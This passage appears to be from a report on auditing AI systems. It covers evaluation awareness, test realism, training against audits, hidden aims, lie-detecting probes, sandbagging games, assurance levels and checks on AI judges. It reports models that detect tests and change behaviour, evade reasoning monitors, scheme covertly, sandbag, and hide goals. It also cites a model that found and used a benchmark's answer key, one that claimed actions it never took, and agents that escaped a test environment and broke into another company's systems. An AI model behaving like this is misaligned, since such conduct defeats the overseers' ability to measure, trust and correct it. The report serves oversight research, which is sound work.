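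Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Souly and colleagues distinguish task cues from setting cues. Task cues are part of the scenario itself, such as unusual authority, access to secrets or conflicting goals. A model that is alone with evidence of fraud and a working email account might well suspect a test. Setting cues come from poor simulation, such as a user who behaves implausibly, a tool whose answers contradict each other, or an obviously planted temptation.

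Auditors can try to remove signs of a test from the setting, but the test often depends on signs in the task itself. For example, an auditor who wants to find out whether a model will resist a shutdown has to threaten to shut it down.

For Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried two remedies on 10 target models. A classifier checked each of the auditor agent's messages before the target saw it and sent back any that seemed implausible to be rewritten. The researchers also edited the seed instructions by adding specific names and places, cutting phrases that hinted that nobody was watching, and moving the temptations to later in the conversation. On Claude models, the two remedies together reduced stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the new seeds alone. These reductions are relative, so a model that used to mention a test in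 20 of 100 transcripts would still do so in 10 or 11 of them with both remedies.

As a side effect, several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had probably missed the temptation, because it now came late and among mundane material. A model that never opens the incriminating file has had no chance to show restraint, so auditors can report separately on the transcripts in which the target did find the temptation.

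### What models say and what they can tell

Anthropic measured only the awareness that models stated, and had no firm evidence about models that recognise a test without mentioning it. One way to look for unstated recognition is to ask the model directly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether its main purpose was to get something done or to measure the model. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three families of closed models, the newest model scored highest.

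If a model answers honestly, asking it to identify a test gives a rough upper limit on how often it would recognise one unprompted. How often it mentions being tested without being asked gives a lower limit. The two can be far apart. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* showed models pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. GPT-5.5 hardly ever mentioned being in a test, but when it compared transcripts, it picked ordinary Petri audits as more realistic only 1% of the time.

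A second copy of the target then criticised the auditor agent's messages and chose the most lifelike versions. Targets almost stopped saying that they were being tested. The audits' win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it takes the audit for real use. Dramatic subject matter explains some of the low win rates, so the researchers also recreated 50 tasks from real coding sessions. Even then, the best single method won less than 20% of comparisons for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

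In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor agent real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In scenarios that tempted the target to cheat on an impossible programming test, the win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. In a scenario about shutdown, it stayed near zero with the same materials. Rewriting that scenario raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%, which suggests that the task itself made the scenario recognizable as a test.

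The same study found that models also mistake real use for tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was especially suspicious of real conversations in which users made harmful requests. This is mildly reassuring, because a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test will also behave well in some real conversations where it matters.

Newer models make the measurements harder to interpret. Forkast, a trade outlet, reports that Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. OpenAI found that Astra models could evade monitors that read their reasoning, though mostly in tests where they were instructed to. Auditors find most stated awareness by reading a model's reasoning, so if a future model mentions tests less often, they will need to work out whether it no longer notices them or just doesn't write it down. Signals inside the model might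 help, but *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that such signals barely correlated with what six open models wrote.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

A model's ability to recognise a test does no harm if the model would behave the same way anyway. The evidence on whether models do so is mixed.

Some of the most direct evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour comes from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on training models not to scheme (pursue goals covertly). *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that covert behaviour became more common when the researchers suppressed thoughts about being in a test in the trained models' reasoning, and less common when they introduced such thoughts. The training had also made the models more aware of their situation, so awareness may explain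 part of the apparent improvement. Awareness can also inflate ability scores. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, then found the answer key and used it.

By contrast, Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the impossible programming tests about as often in the more realistic audits as in the ordinary ones. But the judge picked out the realistic audits about two-thirds of the time, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would act if it were sure that its user was real. Kissane and colleagues suggest that some models may change their behaviour only when they are almost certain. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, though it examined only one open model's behaviour in depth.

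Part of the disagreement may come from treating awareness of being tested as a single thing. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran 55 harmful requests 500 times each on Qwen3-32B and sorted the runs by the kind of test, if any, that the model's reasoning mentioned. The model complied in 57.3% of the runs that mentioned a test of its abilities and 25.2% of those that mentioned a test of its safety. Runs that mentioned no test had the lowest refusal rate. An auditor who reports that stated awareness has halved may therefore have removed mainly the kind that makes little difference to compliance.

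These figures are correlations from one model, on requests chosen because they made it suspicious. Zhuang and Aranguri also inserted sentences about tests into the model's reasoning to look for a causal effect. The choice of sentence changed how often the model complied, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the effect, so the correlation is the safer result to use.

Unrealistic audits can also make a model look worse than it is. *Improving Evaluation Realism* cites a study of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges to misbehave reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. In the paper's own experiments, realism changed the kind of misbehaviour as well as the amount. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, while Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had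 not performed, because the realistic audits contained longer tasks with more room for misreporting. The regulator in the running example is worried about this fault, which the less realistic audits would have understated.

### What a gap between test and use does to a claim

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like real use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims it schemes in at most 10% of real use. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, the real rate is 5 − (−20) = 25%, and the claim is false even though the test result was within the limit.

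They also prove that auditors cannot work out the differential from an average score. Suppose half the conversations in an audit look like tests and half look like real use. A model that lies in every conversation that looks like real use, and in no others, has the same 50% average as a model that lies in half of each kind. However many conversations the auditors add, they cannot tell the two models apart unless they report the halves separately. In many audits even that is impossible, because all the conversations look like tests.

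If a model behaves differently in use than it did in the audit, this affects some audit findings more than others. A transcript of a lie still proves that the model can lie. A rate measured in the audit becomes a weaker estimate of the rate in use. A claim that the rate is below some limit may be completely wrong, particularly for behaviour that the model has a reason to hide.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that auditors estimate the differential by repeating the same tasks on the same version of the model in a more natural setting, then removing suspicious cues one at a time to see which ones matter. Outsiders could do this with ordinary access. But the estimate is only as good as the natural setting, and a model that recognises the test in both settings will show no differential. Where auditors can't construct a credible natural version, the proposal is to report the differential as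 undetermined, which is better than assuming it is zero.

### Tests made from real conversations

The most direct way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier OpenAI model, remove identifying details, keep the opening and have the new model write the next reply. Auditors can then search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how common each will be. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as an addition to red-teaming and targeted tests in the company's pre-release reviews. According to *Improving Evaluation Realism*, models show about as much evaluation awareness in these replays as in real traffic.

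Unlike invented scenarios, replays resemble a sample of real use, which a developer needs to estimate how often its model lies. They are weaker where people will use the new model differently from the old one. If the old model couldn't run programs for an hour at a time, for example, none of its conversations will show it doing so. The earlier replies in a replay also come from the old model, and *EvalDetectBench* found that traces of the original model's style persisted even after another model had rewritten the last nine messages. Developers hold most of the conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers whether outside evaluators could use public collections instead.

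### Training against the audit

A developer whose model fails an audit will normally train it to stop misbehaving and then run the audit again. The model could then pass whether it has learned not to lie in general or only in conversations like those in the audit.

If the developer trains its model only on conversations in which a hurried user asks it to fix a failing program, the model can satisfy all of them by being honest about programs when users are in a hurry. If the training also covers travel bookings, edited files and unsent emails, being honest about its own actions is a simpler way to satisfy them all. Auditors can check whether the model has learned this more general honesty by testing something the training left out, such as whether it falsely claims to have phoned a hotel. If it still lies there, the training has stopped it from lying only in situations like those it was trained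 on.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner published in August 2026, provides the best evidence so far that such training can remove more than the symptom. The researchers gave teams of five AI agents up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten faults, such as deception or flattery, in a small open model. The agents proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes and saw how the model's scores changed on three to five public benchmarks. The researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so the agents could not succeed by improving just one. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers withheld another benchmark entirely.

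For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the score on the withheld benchmark. The researchers then chose one leading method for each fault and tested it with Petri, which generated new scenarios. The trained models did better than the originals for almost every fault and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for methods that human researchers proposed but had no chance to refine.

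When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. This fits the idea that varied tests force a broader change. It also suggests that a developer who trains a model against a single public audit may improve its results on that audit but not its behavior elsewhere.

The result may not hold for larger models. The main experiments used models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and Heidari and colleagues note that evaluation awareness seems to increase with size. A small model may learn to be honest everywhere partly because it is bad at telling when it is being tested. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks. The fixes may also have weakened other abilities. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's check on capabilities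 could not reliably detect falls smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score in about 60 hours, while the released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, reached 72%. Because Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself, a high score is much weaker evidence that the faults were gone. The researchers sensibly rejected any method that increased evaluation awareness, but a check based on what the model says would miss a model that had learned to recognise Petri without saying so.

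Monitors flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had run the same method again, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

A regulator needs to know which tests the developer could have trained against. OpenAI updated its GPT-6 Astra system card in September 2026 to clarify which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. It added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Tests that an outside auditor writes after training are better still, but once the developer fixes what a secret test has found, that test has influenced the training and is weaker evidence about the next version. Auditors therefore need a steady supply of new tests, which AI agents can write far more cheaply than people can.

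### When the system changes

A model's behaviour can change a great deal while its weights stay the same. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven laboratory and household tasks, each with a harmless instruction and a danger somewhere in the scene. In one, a robot has to put away everything that needs to stay cold, but one item is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is only for reagents. Each model was given each task in six settings, ranging from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated robot arm. The information that revealed the danger was always available. If the model declined, a simulated operator pressed it up to three times to go ahead.

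The six models acted unsafely in 14% of chat episodes and in 47% of episodes with the simulated arm. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, so an auditor who had tested it only in chat would have put it among the safest. The three closed models showed no measurable increase, so a new tool does not always make an old result wrong, but the chat results did not predict which models would get worse. In 73% of all unsafe episodes the model had pointed out the danger before acting, so ignorance of the danger was not the main cause.

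New users can have a similar effect. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work on flattery by the UK AI Security Institute, where a model's score differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether users phrased their messages as questions. If the developer in the regulator's example sells its model to a company whose staff mostly give it instructions, an audit based on questions may no longer describe how the model behaves.

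### When a result should expire

Brundage and colleagues would tie each certificate to conditions such as the model's version, its safety settings and how customers access it, and they describe two ways to keep certificates current. A time-limited certificate lapses on a fixed date. A "live" certificate depends on an up-to-date record of the conditions, and auditors flag or downgrade it when a condition changes materially. Fixed dates are easier to administer, but a certificate then remains valid after a bad update and lapses even if nothing has changed. A live certificate avoids both problems if the developer reports changes promptly, but it also requires proof that the model in use is the one the auditors tested.

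In the regulator's example, the certificate might last six months and cover one version of the model, with its current tools and system prompt, when used in English by business customers. Adding a tool that makes phone calls would trigger a review of whether the model makes false claims about calls. A serious incident would also trigger a review, even if nothing in the system had changed, because it would suggest that the audit had missed something.

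Deciding which changes are material is hard. Accountants have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on how large a change in an AI system should trigger re-certification. Auditors would never finish if every edit to a system prompt counted, but *SayDo* suggests that counting only new models would cause them to miss some of the most dangerous changes.

### Running the audit again

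Automation has its clearest advantage here, because if auditors can rerun the tests the night a model is updated, they do not have to guess from a description whether the update matters.

Suppose the model tells a detectable lie in one of every 1,000 test conversations, and the auditors run 3,000 independent conversations each night, so they expect three lies a night. If they raise an alarm at eight or more, they will get about four false alarms a year by chance. If an update triples the rate, they have a 68% chance of noticing on the first night and about a 90% chance by the second.

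The comparison works only if the audit stays the same. A new judge model can shift the scores even if the target hasn't changed, so auditors should run the old judge alongside the new one for a while. An update may also make the target better at recognising the nightly tests, so its score could improve while its behaviour in use gets worse. And a developer that sees the same 3,000 conversations every night could train the model on them. Auditors can keep some conversations fixed for comparison and replace the rest regularly.

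Monitoring real conversations avoids the problem that a model may recognize that it is being tested, and for some faults it is fairly easy to automate. When the model tells a user that it has tested a program, software can check the log to see whether any test ran. It is much harder to check automatically whether the model gave its honest opinion of a business plan. Privacy rules may also prevent outside auditors from reading the conversations, in which case they would have to rely on the developer to run the check.

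Repeated tests can detect a change only in the situations they cover. If a customer connected DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to a robot arm, a nightly audit run in chat would still report about 2% unsafe actions. Someone would have to notice the new connection and write tests for it.

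## Hidden aims and the access needed to look for them

Rerunning an audit doesn't help if the model behaves well only because it detects the audit. Suppose the developer in the regulator's example has two versions of its model. One always reports its actions accurately. The other hides failed work when that earns better user ratings, but reports accurately whenever it detects signs of a test. If it detects the audit every time, both versions produce the same transcripts, and a judge model that reads only those transcripts cannot tell them apart.

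### Why outputs may not be enough

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this worry into a theorem with three assumptions:

- Auditors see the model in only a finite set of interactions.
- The model's behaviour can depend on clues that distinguish a test from real use.
- Some model with a different aim would behave identically in all of those interactions and differently elsewhere.

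Under these assumptions, no procedure based on outputs alone can tell which of the two models the auditors have. If both models behave identically throughout the audit, every possible audit record is equally probable under either one. In Kaur's terms, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the regulator's odds do not change.

A toy simulation shows how large the hidden difference can be. Two software agents had to cross a grid containing lava, and every test layout had blue guardrails. One agent always avoided the lava, while the other took risky shortcuts wherever guardrails were sparse. Over 100,000 simulated runs with guardrails, the agents failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time. When half the layouts had no guardrails, the careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other failed 48.4% of the time.

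AI is unusual to test because a model may detect clues that it is being tested and change its behavior. Every test is finite and leaves some possible failures untested, but engineers still trust a bridge after loading it at a hundred points because steel doesn't behave differently when inspected.

More realistic tests give a model fewer clues, and Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far its behaviour can then change:

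*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

Here *V* is the largest possible difference between a behaviour's probability in tests and its probability in use. *I* measures, in nats, how much the model's input reveals about whether it is being tested or used, assuming both are equally common. If the only clue points the right way 60% of the time, *I* is about 0.02, and the model's rate of lying can differ by at most 20 percentage points between tests and use. If the clue is right 90% of the time, the limit rises to about 86 points, and at 99% the formula gives no limit.

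More realistic audits therefore make concealment harder, but not nearly enough to support a claim about rare lies. To show that the difference is below one in a million, auditors would have to show that *I* is below 0.0000000000005, which nobody could measure. The newest models also recognise ordinary audits almost every time, so the formula gives no useful limit for them.

The theorem's full conclusion also requires perfect concealment. A model that reveals its hidden aim in one test out of 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of concealing it through 3,000 independent tests, so finding nothing in that many tests would be good evidence against such a model. The theorem assumes only that a perfectly concealing model is possible. It doesn't establish how likely ordinary training is to produce one, which a regulator would also want to know.

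Santos-Grueiro showed that a simple concealing model can exist by training a small version of Llama to output a "refuse" label when its system prompt announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when it announced real use. The model chose correctly every time on new requests when the announcements kept their original wording, but in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases when they were reworded.

The detailed counts are weak evidence that varied tests expose a concealed policy. In the 1,440 cases where the reworded prompt still announced an evaluation, the model refused 458 times, gave a malformed answer 982 times, and never complied. An auditor would have noticed that something was wrong without seeing what the model did in real use. This model should also be unusually easy to confuse, because it was small and was trained only briefly on two fixed phrases.

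### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as evidence for claims about capability or bias, but not for claims about hidden objectives. They ask how many laws and standards depend on claims that outputs cannot settle. For each of 21 governance instruments, they estimate the access needed for the evidence it accepts and the access outside verifiers routinely get, and they call the difference the "audit gap". Their scale runs from querying the model, through documents, partial internal access and full internal access, to verification by a state. They rate an instrument green if verifiers already have enough access, amber if special arrangements could close the gap, and red if verifiers do not have the required access at any scale. Only Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit for specific properties such as bias and robustness, is partly green. Article 55 of the EU's AI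 Act is amber, and California's SB 53 is red.

These colours involve a lot of judgement. The table lists behavioural tests and documents as the access for both Article 55 and SB 53. SB 53 is red because Seth and Sankarapu read it as implying that developers can rule out hidden objectives and loss of control. But the law requires developers to publish how they assessed catastrophic risk and what they found, and a developer could do that without claiming that its model has no hidden objective. On this reading, amber could also be a reasonable choice.

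They also checked only four of the 21 rows against the legal texts, and they count four red rows in their discussion, but the table has three. Their main finding held when they recoded five disputed rows, but this is a weak test because the gap comes largely from their premise that behavioural tests cannot support claims of absence, which they kept throughout. They concede that some legislators may have deliberately asked for accountable procedures instead of proof about the model. The coding is most useful as a list of places where readers might mistake compliance for such proof.

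### What people found with more access

Two models that would behave differently in the same situation must differ in their weights or in the software around them. White-box access therefore gives auditors the missing information in principle, but they still have to find it among billions of numbers. Many arrangements fall between black-box and white-box access. With "grey-box" access, for example, auditors might see the probability of each word or some of the internal activity, but not the weights.

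The best-known evidence that access matters comes from a game in which teams of human auditors looked for a model's hidden goal. Anthropic later gave a version of this game to its AI investigator. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that access to the weights and training data let auditors uncover the goal, while a team that could only query the model failed. Only four teams played, too few to rule out differences in skill, and the result doesn't show whether the weights or the training data helped more. The data may have mattered a great deal, because AI auditors in later rounds often found revealing documents in it.

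Auditors did much worse in a game about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests of ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave a team of auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as using too many double negatives. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the auditors classified one model correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly.

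Training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on a single correct example of a test question restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but similar training also improved some harmless models, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A regulator who only wants to know how capable a model is can still train it briefly and then measure it. Taylor and colleagues warn that their artificial sandbaggers may have been easier to restore than a model that underperforms without being made to. Auditors also have no equivalent method for hidden aims, because they can't give the model a correct example of an aim they don't know about.

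### Detecting lies from internal activity

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a model from its internal activity. To build a lie detector, researchers run the model on many answers they have labelled honest or false, record its activity, and train the probe to predict the labels. They can then use the probe on answers whose honesty they do not know.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts for *Telling FIBS*, the largest such effort so far. A reader can recognise the falsehoods in these transcripts from the conversation or from common knowledge. For example, an assistant gives a wrong answer and then says it answered accurately. The researchers wanted to know whether probes trained on these transcripts would also detect lies that no reader could recognise.

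One experiment compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal, though only one was telling the truth. With the models' written reasoning removed, nothing in the transcripts distinguished them, but a probe of their internal activity scored the lie higher than the honest denial 99.5% of the time. For this one question, internal activity provided evidence that, according to the indistinguishability argument, outputs cannot.

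The results were more mixed across eight models with hidden goals. The probe's score on the same measure, AUC, was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of them, 81% and 83% for two others, and 63% for a model trained to underperform at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the last model did not believe it had the goal. A simpler method, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to admitting and denying a lie, had a median AUC of 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. Auditors who can see word probabilities may therefore get much of the probe's benefit without seeing the model's internal activity.

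In these tests, the researchers already knew the specific goal they asked each model about. An auditor would have to guess which goal to ask about, and could ask hundreds of questions without naming the right one. AI agents could at least write and ask such questions cheaply.

A more serious limit appeared in a model that secretly steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaved normally for free users. When the system prompt described the user as a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, with a 2% false-alarm rate. It caught only 2% of them when the prompt described a free-tier user. The researchers suggest that the model's free-tier "persona" may not believe it has the goal. An audit that never activates a hidden aim may therefore find no trace of it in the model's internal activity either, even though the weights still contain it.

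Probes look more useful for catching harmful behaviour as it happens. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested them on agents secretly instructed to pursue a second, unwanted task. For one large model, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the secret task began than did an AI monitor that read the agent's actions.

### How far to trust a lie detector

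Four months earlier, a UK AI Security Institute study, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), had reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The researchers tested four lie detectors, first on models instructed to lie and then on 13 models trained to keep a secret. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. The three detectors that used internal activity or word probabilities scored 0.81–0.85 on instructed lies but 0.50–0.65 on trained ones. The fourth, a judge that read the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their secrets.

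Hollinsworth and colleagues reused seven of these models and did much better, probably because their training set was larger and more varied. Some of the difference may also come from the measure. AUC shows how well a detector ranks lies above honest answers, whereas balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold for raising an alarm, so a detector with a high AUC can still have low balanced accuracy if its threshold is badly set.

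Cooney and colleagues found an example of this in a well-known 2025 study of deception probes, which had reported that its probes caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false-alarm rate. After they corrected an error in how the released code set the threshold, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%. Seth and Sankarapu had cited the study as evidence that probes work and used its results to set the pass mark for their proposed audits, an AUC of at least 0.95. The correction does not affect AUC, but it suggests that basing a pass mark on AUC alone would be a mistake.

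How well probes must work depends on how auditors use them. Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, which they call the "weak hope". The "strong hope" is that lie detectors will support confident claims, such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal, and they consider this well out of reach.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers need models they know are lying to measure a detector's accuracy, and finding out what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore test detectors only on models whose lies leave some other evidence, such as written reasoning. These tests leave out the models a regulator worries about most, which lie without leaving such evidence.

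Auditors can still report a narrower result. For the model in the regulator's example, they might report that they asked it about 200 specific hidden aims, under both business and consumer settings, and that the probe flagged none of its denials as false. They might also report what share of false denials the same probe caught in comparable test models. These results would be real evidence, but they would not certify that the model has no hidden aim.

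### Where interpretability tools fall short

How well a probe detects deception also depends on the type of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes for 16 types and found that only half of the probes ranked among the top three at detecting their own type. Many of the probes may have detected a general intention to deceive, which would be useful, but the researchers did not test them on agents that plan and use tools.

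Some newer tools are language models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied such readers after extra training on models that were hiding a secret word. The extra training could leave the readers with a blind spot for that word instead of making them better at finding it. Asking a reader how confident it is helps auditors discard weak answers, but *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that confident wrong answers remain possible.

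Test models can distort a tool's measured accuracy. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published models that followed a hidden rule when making decisions such as whether to buy a car. Training had damaged these models and made their written reasoning easy to distinguish from the original model's. The researchers then retrained them more gently and tested them with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activity into words. The tool improved most at exposing the rule in the models that regained the most general ability, so the damage had made it look worse than it was. Narrow training can also leave traces in a model's internal activity, and these make a tool look better than it is.

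AI auditors also struggle to use internal evidence. In *AuditBench*, the tools that helped the auditor agent most did not require access to the target's internal activity. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes an "automation bottleneck" in which agents have trouble combining many small signals into one explanation, although people have used internal tools to uncover hidden objectives. A probe avoids some of this difficulty because it returns a single score for each answer, but the agent still has to choose the questions and decide what to do with a high score.

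### Trading access against data and compute

Developers resist giving auditors internal access because it can expose trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues investigated whether auditors could make up for limited access with more queries or more computing power. They simulated the auditor with a small neural network and trained it for three tasks:

- **Fairness:** estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups.
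- **Manipulation:** detect when a developer has answered a query with the model's response to a different input.
- **Lie detection:** decide whether a language model's reply is a lie.

For each task, the researchers varied how much of the target the auditor could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large its network was. They ran the training 64 times for each combination of these settings.

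| Task and models tested | More queries or transcripts | Larger auditor network | More internal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness (1,650 small classifiers) | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 for all but the smallest networks | Error falls by 0.02–0.10 | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 |
| Manipulation (1,500 small classifiers) | Little gain beyond about 100 queries | Little gain beyond the smallest networks | AUC rises by about 0.19 in total, from 0.50 |
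| Lie detection (four language models) | AUC rises by 0.17 without internal access and 0.06 with it | AUC rises by at most 0.035 | AUC rises by 0.13 with one layer, then by 0.01 or less per extra layer |

Internal access adds little to a fairness audit because the audit measures an average of outputs, but auditors need it to detect a substituted answer. Suppose a bank's auditor submits one loan application and the developer returns the model's decision on another. A bare "yes" or "no" looks the same whether or not the developer made the switch, so an auditor who sees only the decision can only guess whether it was substituted.

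When auditors tried to detect lies, access to the model's internal activity could partly make up for having fewer transcripts. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal activity, the AUC was 0.90. With 100 transcripts and activity from the layer nearest the output, it was 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and that same layer, it was 0.98. A developer might therefore satisfy an auditor by revealing one layer instead of the whole model.

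These figures apply only to the kind of lie in the training data, where a system prompt had told the model to deceive. On other kinds, the average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. For one kind, it fell to 0.49 on Llama, no better than guessing. Adding training transcripts usually made the detector slightly worse on unfamiliar lies, probably because it became too specialised. This is a serious problem when looking for hidden aims, because auditors have no confirmed examples of the lies they most want to catch.

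The exchange rates between access, data and compute are too uncertain to write into a regulation. The fairness and manipulation results come from tiny classifiers, and "compute" meant the size of the auditor's network, not thousands of conversations run by AI agents. The study also left out access to the weights and training data, which the successful teams in the hidden-goal game had. Still, Goyal and colleagues make a good case for specifying all three together for each kind of claim.

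### The four AI Assurance Levels

In practice, outsiders may get very little access even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues describe what happened after OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

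The table below sets out the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose. Their cost estimates are rough, and their readiness estimates date from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditors assume | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and some internal information | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–$600,000; feasible now |
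| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews | The samples they check are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving them | $1 million or more; expected by mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, training data and detailed logs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year; possibly early 2027 |
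| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks or break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year; possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, depended on large investments starting soon. At AAL-3, auditors would need to track a company's computing power well enough to notice a large undisclosed training run, which is technically hard. They would also need cryptographic records of how the company trained each model and a secure way to examine its most valuable secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried secure hardware for such examinations, but only on small systems outside production. AAL-4 would also require tamper-evident logs across the whole infrastructure and physical tests of the hardware.

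Some of the obstacles are organisational. At AAL-3, a company would have to let auditors examine every system and decision for years, and an oversight body would need unredacted reports. AAL-4 would probably require government involvement as well.

The levels mainly protect against a company that deceives its auditors. An honest company can still be wrong about its own model, and complete training records do not show what aims the model learned. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to look for sandbagging from AAL-2 upwards and to study models' internals extensively at AAL-3, but they list unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques among the uncertainties remaining at that level. Even a high-level certificate would therefore need a separate statement of how well the auditors' methods detect hidden aims.

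### What formal proof could cover

A mathematical proof could avoid the problem of untested cases. It needs an exact description of the property, the system and its possible inputs, and an argument that covers every input. Nobody has an exact definition of deceiving a user that would apply to every possible conversation. Even with such a definition, the proof would have to account for the effects of billions of weights.

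Proofs are more practical for the ordinary software around a model. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues call for formally verified tools to record where models and data came from, so that outsiders can rely on the records. Developers could also prove that an agent's payment software never sends money without a person's approval. Such a proof would limit the harm a hidden aim could do, but it wouldn't show that the model has no hidden aim.

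The developer in the regulator's example could add a "tests passed" badge and prove that the software displays it only when the log contains a successful test. If the log is accurate and the hardware works, the model could not produce a false badge, whatever its aims. It could still falsely claim in its own message that the tests had passed, so users would have to know to look for the badge.

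## How an AI auditor can itself be checked

Although a developer can prove that a badge appears only when the log contains a successful test, nobody can prove that a judge model recognises every lie. If the regulator doubts the judge, the auditors could use a second model to review its scores, but the regulator could doubt that model for the same reasons, and a third would have the same problem. To settle the doubt, auditors have to rely at some point on something other than a model's assessment.

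### What can end the regress

The most direct way to check an AI auditor is to test it on known flaws. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presents auditing games as a way to answer "Did our audit catch everything?", and the same idea works for a judge. Auditors can mix 300 transcripts containing known lies into the judge's queue. If the judge flags them all, it probably misses no more than 1% of lies like those, by the same arithmetic that applies to a clean audit result.

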